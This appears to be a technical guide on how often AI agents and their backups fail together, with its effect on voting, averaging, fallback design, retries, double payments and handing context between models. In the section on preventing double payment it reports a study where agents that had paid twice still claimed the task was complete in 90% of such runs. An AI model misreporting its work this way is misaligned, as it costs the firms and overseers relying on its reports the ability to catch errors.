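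Before their market simulations, the researchers ran a panel experiment in which seven models each decided how much of an asset to buy or sell in 64 scenarios. They averaged each model's five attempts per scenario, removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value, and measured how closely the remainders matched for each pair of models. Across the 21 pairs, more capable models behaved more alike (p ≤ 0.001 on two different measures of capability). Sharing a provider made no significant difference (p = 0.39 and 0.28).

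However, this experiment was unlikely to detect a provider effect. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them form only three same-company pairs, against eighteen cross-company pairs. With so few same-company pairs, a non-significant result is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. The capability result is firmer, but it also rests on seven models, including a very small Llama. A weak model that trades erratically will correlate poorly with all the others, which could explain part of that result. The tasks also differ, because Kim and colleagues compared wrong answers to questions with a known answer, whereas the remainder of a trade may be a reasonable response to a trend or an analyst's opinion.

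Other researchers have since compared pairs of models within and across families (sets of related models, usually from one developer). Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 commercial and open models. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models to see whether pairs would accept the same false claims. They judged this mainly by using two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' internal activity.

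| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Using models from different families usually lowers the correlation between their errors, but not by much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no distinguishable family effect when small models estimated unknown quantities.

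A firm cares about how often both models are wrong, and Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families did almost nothing to reduce this. With the first classifier, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With the second classifier, the rate was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

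If two models from the same family are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives a 4.2% chance that both are wrong on a given question. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces that chance to 3.3%. But if the replacement is wrong 15% of the time, the chance is 4.3% even at the lower correlation, and the firm has gained nothing.

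Using a different provider probably helps a little against shared mistakes, if its model is about as accurate. The pairing most worth avoiding is two versions built on the same base model. The rate of shared mistakes varies between individual pairs by more than the average effect of using a different provider, so a firm should measure the pair it intends to use. Protection against outages is a much stronger reason to have a second provider.

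### Predicting shared mistakes from ordinary text

Measuring how often two models make the same mistake usually requires questions with known answers, which can be expensive to prepare. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou proposed a way to estimate the risk without such questions. Their idea is that models that produce text in similar ways are likely to fail in similar ways, even on unrelated tasks.

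They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected many responses to each. Then they used a compression program, which shortens a file by finding patterns in it. For two responses x and y, the distance is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

where C is the compressed length and xy is the two responses joined together. If the second response adds few new patterns to the first, the joined file is barely longer than one response alone and the distance is small. Length and the mix of characters also affect compression, so the researchers repeated the calculation with the characters of every response in random order and removed whatever part of the distance the scrambled versions predicted. The remainder reflects how the text is organised.

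They compared this score with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, after correcting for chance. Pairs whose text differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten. The average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. This relationship is modest, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. With two better measures of similarity in meaning, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and −0.11.

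Tieman and Markou also used the score to pick groups of five models. Under majority vote, the selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 against 71.6. When four of the five models had to agree, the main difference was that the selected groups declined to answer more often.

The tests of the method did not include agents that use tools or carry out several steps. For now, a firm could use the method to narrow twenty candidate models down to five before paying for a proper test, but it is too weak to show that a particular main model and backup are safe together.

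### Testing one's own agents

A firm that runs its own test should use its own tasks. The pet-shop chain could take several hundred past orders from its logs and have staff work out the right decision for each, without seeing what either agent decided. Both agents should run with the tools and price feeds they normally use. If the chain tested only the underlying models, it would miss that both agents accept a price of £3.20 for a sack of dog food because they read the same feed.

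The chain should save the whole decision each time, since a record of right and wrong can't show whether two mistakes match. Each agent should also repeat each task a few times, because its answers can vary. Comparing the main agent with a second copy of itself provides a baseline. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. If a backup's errors match the main agent's nearly as often as the copy's do, the backup adds little.

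Results for routine and hard tasks need to be reported separately, because difficulty alone can produce a correlation that looks like a shared habit. Suppose two agents attempt 1,000 tasks. Each errs on 1% of the 900 routine tasks and half of the 100 hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Both agents are wrong on about 25 tasks, when between three and four would be expected from their overall error rates, and the error correlation is 0.39. In the stress test *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), which provides one of the few results from agent-like tasks, five models searching the web all failed on the same 244 of 423 questions. This result is hard to interpret because the questions may simply have been too hard for any of them.

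One way to separate the two effects is to sort tasks by how much people disagree about them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, measured by disagreement among 100 people. This kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the models' errors. The correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explained little of the overlap, although models may find different questions hard than people do.

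The overall figure measures how often the chain's backup fails when the main agent does, whatever the reason. The figures for each group show where those shared failures occur. If most of them are on hard cases, sending those cases to a person will probably help more than buying another model. If the agents also fail together on routine cases, the chain should look for a shared prompt, feed or model tendency.

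The chain should have somebody recheck every task that all the agents seem to get wrong, because a mistake in the answer key looks the same as a failure by every agent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* audited its answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible errors, though removing them changed the models' shared error only slightly.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for live work that nobody has marked. The firm asks both agents whether an invoice matches the order and, separately, whether it differs from the order. Each agent should say yes to exactly one question. If both agents say yes to both, they share an error, and the firm can tell this without knowing whether the invoice matches. The check can't detect cases where both agents give answers that are consistent but wrong.

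The firm should repeat the whole test whenever a vendor updates its model or anyone changes the prompts or tools. An update can make the two agents more alike even if it makes each one more accurate. The firm should also replace some of the tasks each time, because developers may have tuned the agents to the old ones.

### Why rare disasters escape the tests

A test of a few hundred tasks is too small to reliably measure joint failures that happen once in ten thousand tasks. If two agents never fail together in 500 tasks, their true joint failure rate could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a firm that makes 2,000 payments a day would have twelve joint errors a day.

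Even exact pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In one case, A and B fail on the first question, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and nobody on the fourth. In another, all three fail on the first question and each fails alone on a different one of the other three. Every pair shares exactly one error in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the second case and on none in the first.

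Chen found a gap of this kind in real data. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths questions, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 questions, some of which may have faulty answer keys, but a firm that relied on the pairwise figures would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

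A larger sample of ordinary tasks would narrow these estimates, but it still might not contain the conditions that cause a disaster. Logs from a year without incidents include no corrupted price feeds or new kinds of fraud. Attackers also choose inputs that cause errors. A thief who finds an invoice that both agents wrongly approve will send it repeatedly, so a kind of invoice that was one in a million in the test may make up half of the next day's invoices. The firm therefore has to write some test cases itself, such as a false price, a changed bank account or a supplier that doesn't exist, and count those results separately, because nobody knows how often such cases will occur.

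## Calculating what a second or third agent adds

Once a firm knows how often its agents fail, alone and together, it can work out what another one would add. Suppose an agent mishandles 1% of invoices. The firm adds a second agent with the same error rate and sends any disagreement to a person, so a mistake gets through only if both agents make it. If their errors are independent, that happens on 0.01 × 0.01 of invoices, or one in 10,000. A third independent agent would cut this to one in a million. In general, N independent agents that each fail with probability p all fail with probability pᴺ, so here each extra agent cuts the rate of uncaught mistakes by a factor of 100.

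### Adding a common cause

This calculation ignores common causes, a problem that nuclear engineers have worked on longest. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to a US reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method in use is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that takes out every copy at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. Each agent then has a shared failure rate of βp and a separate failure rate of (1 − β)p. Two agents fail together if the common cause strikes or if both happen to fail separately:

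both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of cases, and 10% of those failures have a cause that affects both. Both agents then fail from the shared cause on 0.1% of cases, and from separate causes on 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, nearly eleven times the 0.01% expected if the agents failed independently.

| Agents | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
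|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

The second agent is still worth buying because it prevents about nine in ten failures. A third adds almost no protection because the remaining 0.1% is a risk floor, which stays however many agents the firm adds.

When failures are rare, β nearly equals the error correlation between two agents (0.099 here). A firm that measures a correlation of 0.4 on its own tasks can therefore start with a β of about 40%.

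The model's weak point is its assumption that a common cause makes either every agent fail or none. That suits a false price in a shared feed, but an oddly worded invoice may mislead most agents and not all. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of nine agents in which a shared failure changes every agent's error rate, but each agent still errs separately.

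### Averaging estimates

Some agents produce a number instead of a decision. The pet-shop chain might ask N agents to estimate next week's sales of dog food and take the average. Let σ² be the variance of each agent's error, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances of σ² each, and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, counting every pair in both orders. Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N²:

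variance of the average = (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term divided by N shrinks as agents join, because their separate errors partly cancel. The other term, ρσ², doesn't depend on N. It comes from errors that the agents make in the same direction, which averaging can't cancel, so it is the risk floor for estimates.

If each agent's typical error (its standard deviation) is 10 sacks and the correlation between agents' errors is 0.4, averaging two agents brings the typical error down to 8.4 sacks. Five agents bring it to 7.2 and a hundred to 6.4, but no number of agents can bring it below 6.3. If the errors were independent, five agents would bring it to 4.5.

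Equivalently, N agents with correlation ρ do as well as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand does about as well as ten independent members. At a correlation of 0.4, the limit is 2.5.

The formula covers only how much the errors vary. If every agent also overestimates sales by five sacks on average, so does the average of their estimates, and that bias is in addition to the floor.

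### Putting decisions to a vote

Agents can vote on decisions such as "pay" or "hold", which can't be averaged. If three independent agents are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. With five such agents, it is right 99.1% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. If they are each right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

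In the invoice example, with 1% errors of which 10% are shared, a majority of three agents is wrong on 0.124% of invoices, slightly worse than the 0.108% for two agents. But two agents disagree on about 1.8% of invoices, and a person has to settle each of those, whereas three agents always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question.

A vote removes the errors that only one agent makes, so most of the errors that survive it are shared. When all three agents in the example are wrong, the common cause is almost always responsible. A manager who sees three approvals and assumes the agents err independently will put the chance of a mistake at one in a million. It is really about one in a thousand, because all three agents may have repeated the same false price.

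*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily advice on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they all said "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, while Zhang calculates that a majority of independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time.

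The agreement is somewhat overstated, because Zhang counts only "buy" and "sell" as calls and leaves out days when any model's output was "hold". More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", mostly when another model made no call. Even so, an investor who treated three "buys" as three independent opinions was badly mistaken. Unanimous "buys" were right only seven to nine percentage points more often than the stocks rose overall.

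### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, which applies voting to software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. Airbus used a related idea, differently written programs, in the A320's flight controls. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

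The method assumes that separate teams make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran each one on a million more.

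Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four of the students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined involved programs from both universities.

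The data do not justify abandoning N-version programming, although many engineers took this result as a reason to do so. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not mean the method never works. They also had every possible group of three programs vote on outputs, and Littlewood and colleagues report that the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. Some groups were still considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee the reliability of any particular group.

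### Why hard inputs defeat separate teams

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown that programs can fail together even if their authors never influence one another. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. This is a measure of how hard the input is. Two teams working separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

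both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The independence calculation includes only (average of θ)². It is right only if the variance of θ is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard, which is almost never true of real tasks.

Suppose every agent gets the same 98% of invoices right, and each of the other 2% would mislead half of the agents a firm could buy. An agent picked at random fails on 1% of invoices, as before. Two agents both fail on a quarter of the hard invoices, or 0.5% of all invoices, which is fifty times the rate if their failures were independent. Adding a third agent halves the rate at which all of them fail, to 0.25%, so it helps much more here than in the beta-factor model. But a majority vote of three is no more accurate than a single agent, because both are wrong on half of the hard invoices.

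If an invoice would mislead more than half of the available agents, extra voters make a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee showed that, as voters are added, the vote's failure rate approaches a risk floor equal to the share of inputs that mislead more than half of all programs, plus half the share that mislead exactly half. Correlation alone therefore doesn't limit a large committee. If a shared influence makes agents less accurate but always leaves more than half of them right, the majority still converges on the truth, as *Odds Law* also proves. The floor remains in models where the shared influence is sometimes strong enough to mislead most agents. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves for one such model that no rule based only on the votes can remove it.

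Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varies, so they tried several hypothetical patterns. In one, where no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail, it took 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula. In another, where a few inputs caused more than half of the programs to fail, seven versions were better than any larger number.

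Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for one program are easy for the other, the covariance of their failures can be negative, meaning that they fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose 2% of invoices carry a forged letterhead and a language model mishandles half of them. A simple program that compares each bank account with the supplier's file would catch those, but it might mishandle half of a different 2%, where the supplier really has changed banks. Each program would then fail on 1% of invoices, but never on the same invoice.

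This is the best theoretical argument for diversity, but it applies only when different tasks are hard for different methods. Giving one team a different programming language or one agent a different brand of model may not achieve that.

### Programs written by AI agents

Paying several teams to write the same program used to multiply its cost, so N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical work. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people are experimenting with many versions again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes.

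In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the same missile specification to five coding agents, running a total of 23 models, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million more. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They then took a majority vote within each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs.

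| | One program | Vote of three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures in a million tests | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures in the worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting helped even though the programs did not fail independently. The counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests and two other programs shared failures on ten other tests. Voting removed every failure that only one program had. But about 31% of the groups contained at least two of the 18, and in those groups the majority was wrong on all 419 tests.

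Most of the drop from 387 to 131 is due to a single bad program, which produced 56% of all the individual failures. Without it, voting would have reduced the mean only from about 173 to about 123. So for a buyer who picks programs at random, voting mainly protects against choosing a very bad one.

The main shared mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification required. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in different languages and from different brands of agent made this mistake, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict for a hard input. But none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed, so any one of them would have failed less often than the average group of three. A buyer couldn't have known that from the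 acceptance tests, because all 48 programs passed them.

The experiment used only one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed basic checks and counted a program, or a voting group, as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. They also calculated how much voting would have raised reliability if failures had been independent, and what share of that gain the groups achieved.

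| Group | Reliability, three programs | Reliability, five programs | Share of possible gain, three programs | Share of possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All programs from one model | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Programs from at least two models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models is clearly better than using a single model, measured by the share of possible gain. Same-model groups look more reliable only because the best models wrote more programs that passed the basic checks, and so supplied more of those groups. The share of possible gain corrects for this. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and varying the prompt made hardly any difference. The choice of models also mattered. Groups drawn from the two models with the least correlated failures achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and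 69% with five.

The most reliable pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the best single model's 0.98. A firm that can identify the best model may do better by using it alone than by letting weaker ones outvote it. Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, which is where a firm would most want a backup.

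The models in this study were not the largest available, and stronger ones may do better. Both experiments tested finished programs, whose faults stay the same on every run. Agents that decide each case afresh, using tools and live data, may share more or fewer faults than these programs did.

### How many copies are worth buying

Buyers should therefore first estimate how much of the agents' failure rate comes from shared causes, because that determines how many copies are worth paying for. The beta-factor calculation below shows how much difference this makes, assuming each agent fails on 1% of cases.

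| Share of failures in common | Two agents both fail | Three agents all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 40% | 0.404% | 0.400% |

A third agent halves the remaining risk only when the shared fraction is about as small as the failure rate. With a shared fraction of 40%, the firm would reduce its risk far more by making its two agents less alike than by adding a third. Reducing the shared fraction to 20%, perhaps by giving the checker its own source of prices, would cut joint failures to 0.206%.

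A rough estimate of the shared fraction can be enough to decide whether to add a third agent. Suppose the main agent fails on 50 of 5,000 test cases and the backup also fails on 12 of those 50. The shared fraction is then about 24%, with a 95% interval from roughly 14% to 37%. Even 14% is far too high for a third agent of the same kind to be worth buying.

Proving that joint failures are very rare takes much more testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand requires about 4,600 cases in a row without a failure, and ten times as many for one in ten thousand. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software requires. A firm therefore shouldn't multiply two small failure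 rates and present the result as the risk of joint failure.

Before buying a third agent that works differently, the firm can run it on the 12 cases that the other two got wrong. If it also fails on 11 of them, it has the same weakness. If it gets ten right, the beta-factor model overestimated how often this agent would fail with the others, and the firm should collect more joint failures to see whether the result holds. The firm must also let the third agent block a payment on its own, because in a majority vote the other two would outvote it on all of those cases.

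## Building and testing a fallback

A backup that did well on old test cases still has to take over during live work, often in the same minutes as thousands of other firms' backups. Whether it works depends on the kind of fallback, how the firm switches to it and whether anyone has rehearsed the switch.

### What can take over

The table starts with the fallback most like the main agent and ends with doing nothing.

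| Fallback | When a supplier stops | When agents share a mistake | When agents herd | When a fault passes between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model on another cloud | Helps, unless the model itself becomes unavailable | No help | No help | No help |
| Another provider's model | Helps, unless the two share a cloud or login | Helps a little | No help, and many firms may rush to it together | Helps a little |
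| A model the firm runs itself | Helps | Helps a little | Avoids the rush for capacity, but may place the same orders | Helps a little |
| A simple rule-based program | Helps with routine cases | Often helps | Depends on whether competitors use the same rule | Ignores hostile text, but not wrong numbers |
| A person | Helps, if they can log in | Often helps | Slows it down | Often helps |
| A safe stop | Work waits | Prevents further mistakes | Stops adding to it, though many firms stopping at once is also a shock | Stops passing it on |

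Only an outage triggers a fallback by itself. For the other three routes, a person or a system must first notice that a running agent is wrong.

The easiest fallback to add is a second copy of the same model, because the prompts carry over unchanged. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. But both copies make the same mistakes and may become unavailable at the same time. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an August 2026 opinion piece by a director at the software-support company Origina, describes organisations that lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models almost overnight because of one outside decision. The debate over restoring access was mainly about export controls and compliance deadlines.

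Another provider's model would probably remain available after such a decision. It gives less protection against shared mistakes, since models from different families err together nearly as often as models from the same family. A model on the firm's own machines has the same weakness and may be less capable, but no supplier can withdraw it and no other customers compete for it. The firm pays for machines that are idle most of the time.

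A rule-based program fails on different cases from a language model. The pet-shop chain could write a program that repeats last week's order from approved suppliers if each price is within 10% of the last invoice. It would reject the £3.20 sack of dog food, but it couldn't deal with a new supplier.

People can handle unusual cases, but slowly. When an airport's display boards fail, staff write the flights on whiteboards, which are hard to read and keep up to date.

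A safe stop means the agent starts nothing new, finishes or cancels what it has begun, and leaves a list of what remains. It suits tasks where a delay does less harm than a mistake. The chain can go two days without ordering, but a hospital that runs out of gloves can't treat patients. A firm therefore needs to choose a fallback for each task. The chain might give routine orders to the rule-based program and urgent, unusual ones to a buyer, and let everything else wait.

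AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, meaning different methods of getting the same result. Around 2001, Amazon's web servers read shipping speeds from a local store of recent data, and queried the main database directly if that store failed. This worked for months. Then all the local stores failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, as did Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

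Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable, but a pet-shop chain can't do that when the main system is another company's model. It can follow AWS's other advice and run the backup all the time. If the backup handles a tenth of real orders every day, its faults show up during normal operation.

### Deciding when to switch

The switching software needs a time limit after which it counts a request as failed, because a service can slow down without returning an error. If the limit is too long, agents keep waiting, but if it is too short, the software counts healthy requests as failed during a slight slowdown, and retrying them can turn the slowdown into an outage. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms and setting the limit to match. For a rate of 0.1%, the limit is the time within which 99.9% of requests normally finish.

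Language models need generous time limits because their response times vary widely. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) switched conversations from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one. The median response took 4.3 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 18. A ten-second limit would have cut off at least 5% of requests that were going to succeed.

A timeout doesn't show where the fault is. Brooker (2019), an Amazon engineer, points out that different parts of a network often disagree about which systems are healthy, and that a firm can switch to the unhealthy side by mistake. Before switching, the software should send a small test request to both the main service and the fallback. If neither responds, the firm's own network or login service may have failed, and changing models won't help.

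Retrying a request often works when a failure is brief, but it makes an overload worse. In an AWS example, five layers of software each try a failing request three times, so one customer's request becomes 3⁵, or 243, requests to the database. An agent can easily have three such layers: the agent itself, the code library it uses and the switching software. Only one of them should retry. It should wait longer after each failure, add a random delay so that customers don't all retry at once, and give up soon. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* suggests limiting the retries each running program can make, for example to 60 a minute, after which it stops retrying failed requests.

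Pandey and Singh ran into this problem while building their test. They moved 100 simultaneous conversations to a free version of Gemini that accepted 15 requests a minute. The rejected conversations all waited exactly two seconds and retried together, until the backup was locked out and the switching software crashed. Their remedy is to double the wait after each failure, up to 30 seconds, and add a random fraction of a second. This spreads out the retries, but it is enough only if the backup has enough capacity. Even if each conversation retries only every 30 seconds, 100 of them still send 200 requests a minute to a service that accepts 15.

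### Preventing double payment

Suppose the purchasing agent asks the bank to pay a supplier £4,000 and gets no response before the time limit. The bank may never have received the request, it may have paid but the confirmation was lost, or the request may still be in a queue. The supplier could receive £8,000 if the backup pays again, or nothing if it doesn't.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on this problem over 25,930 runs in six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Some actions took effect but returned an error. When the agent could look up what had happened, leading models told to do everything exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the request was still on its way, the leading models checked, found nothing and tried again, and both requests took effect in 56% of runs.

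Better models can't fix this, because an agent that sees a timeout and then an empty record can't tell a lost request from a late one. Li proves that any agent that would eventually resend a lost request will also resend one that is late enough. Waiting works reliably only when the longest possible delay is known. When delays were irregular, even waiting an hour per run worked less well than changing the service itself.

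That change is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request. The service carries out only one request with a given label and answers any repeat with the original result. When every service in the simulation accepted keys, the models used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

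A backup is especially likely to make up a new key, because it never sent the first request. Ordinary software outside both models should create the key from the order number and save it before any payment goes out. After a switch, the backup can resend each unconfirmed payment with its saved key. This works only through the same payment company, because another company has no record of the key. Payments that have to go through a different company, or through a service that doesn't use keys, should wait until a person has checked the account.

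Li's percentages describe what agents do after a deliberate fault, so they don't show how often agents pay twice in normal use. The agent's own report is a poor check for duplicates, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

### Handing over the agent's memory

The backup also needs a record of what the main agent was doing. Pandey and Singh gave a model a fact at the start of a conversation, such as a passcode, and simulated an outage just as the user asked for it. When the switching software forwarded the whole conversation, the backup answered correctly in 744 of 750 cases. When the software forwarded only the last message, which didn't contain the fact, the backup never answered correctly. This failure is easy to miss in practice because monitoring software records a successful response in both cases.

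Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which sells switching software, but they also report a failure in their own test software. When 100 conversations ran at once, an early version mixed up the conversation histories, and the backup was right only about 28% of the time. At a bank, the same bug could show one customer another customer's details.

Switching models partway through a conversation can change the results, even when the second model has a complete record of what came before. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested nine models from several providers by having one write the early part of a conversation and another write the last response. On a test of following instructions, the second model's success rate ranged from almost 8 percentage points lower than when it wrote the whole conversation (Claude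 Haiku 4.5 after GPT-5-nano) to 13 points higher (GPT-5-nano after Claude Sonnet 4.5). The change was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairings, whereas chance alone would produce about four.

How much of the old model's record to give the new one seems to depend on which model is stronger. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through shopping, travel and web-search tasks. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) did the same with software repairs, where the new model always kept the files the old one had edited.

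| Switch | Success with the full record | Success with less |
|---|---|---|
| Strong to weak, mixed tasks (Qwen 27B to Qwen 4B) | 28.6% | 14.7% with a summary |
| Weak to strong, mixed tasks (Qwen 4B to Qwen 27B) | 23.7% | 29.9% with a summary |
| Strong to weak, software (Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5) | 65.6% | 60.9% with only the edited files |
| Weak to strong, software (Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7) | 69.2% | 72.4% with only the edited files |

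Choi and colleagues found that the new model copies the old one's habits, such as how much detail it puts in a search query. This helps a weak model that takes over from a strong one, but holds back a strong model that takes over from a weak one. For the switch from Haiku to Opus in the last row of the table, discarding Haiku's work and starting again would have had a higher success rate (79.2%) than continuing with either the full record or only the edited files. It would have cost $0.90 a task, compared with $1.61 with the full record and $0.81 with only the edited files.

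A backup is usually weaker than the main model, so it should get the full record during an outage. When the main model returns, it should get a summary, or just the current list of orders. The main model can't start from scratch, as a coding agent can, because the backup has already sent payments. If the firm switches because the main agent was wrong, however, the full record contains the error, so the backup should get only facts that somebody has checked against another source. Both studies tested planned switches between working models, and Ganz and colleagues never switched between providers, so these results are a starting point for a firm's own tests.

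Different models can also follow the same instructions differently. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared how well GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek kept to the same instructions under pressure. Gemma's compliance rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than GLM's and about 2.5 points higher than DeepSeek's. At 2,000 payments a day, a three-point difference amounts to 60 payments. The backup therefore needs its own version of the prompt and its own tests. Khraishi and colleagues suggest replaying old conversations through a candidate backup. The pet-shop chain could do this with past orders, cutting each one off halfway and asking the backup to finish it without placing a real order.

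### When the backup has no room

Suppose providers A, B and C carry 50, 30 and 20 units of work, each running at 70% of its capacity, and then A stops.

| Provider | Work | Capacity | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 71.4 | None, because it has stopped |
| B | 30 | 42.9 | 12.9 |
| C | 20 | 28.6 | 8.6 |

B and C can absorb only about 21 of A's 50 units, which leaves more than a quarter of all the work undone, even if every customer has a contract with a second provider. To take on all of A's work, B and C would need a total capacity of 100 units. They normally carry 50, so they would have to run at 50% of capacity in normal times.

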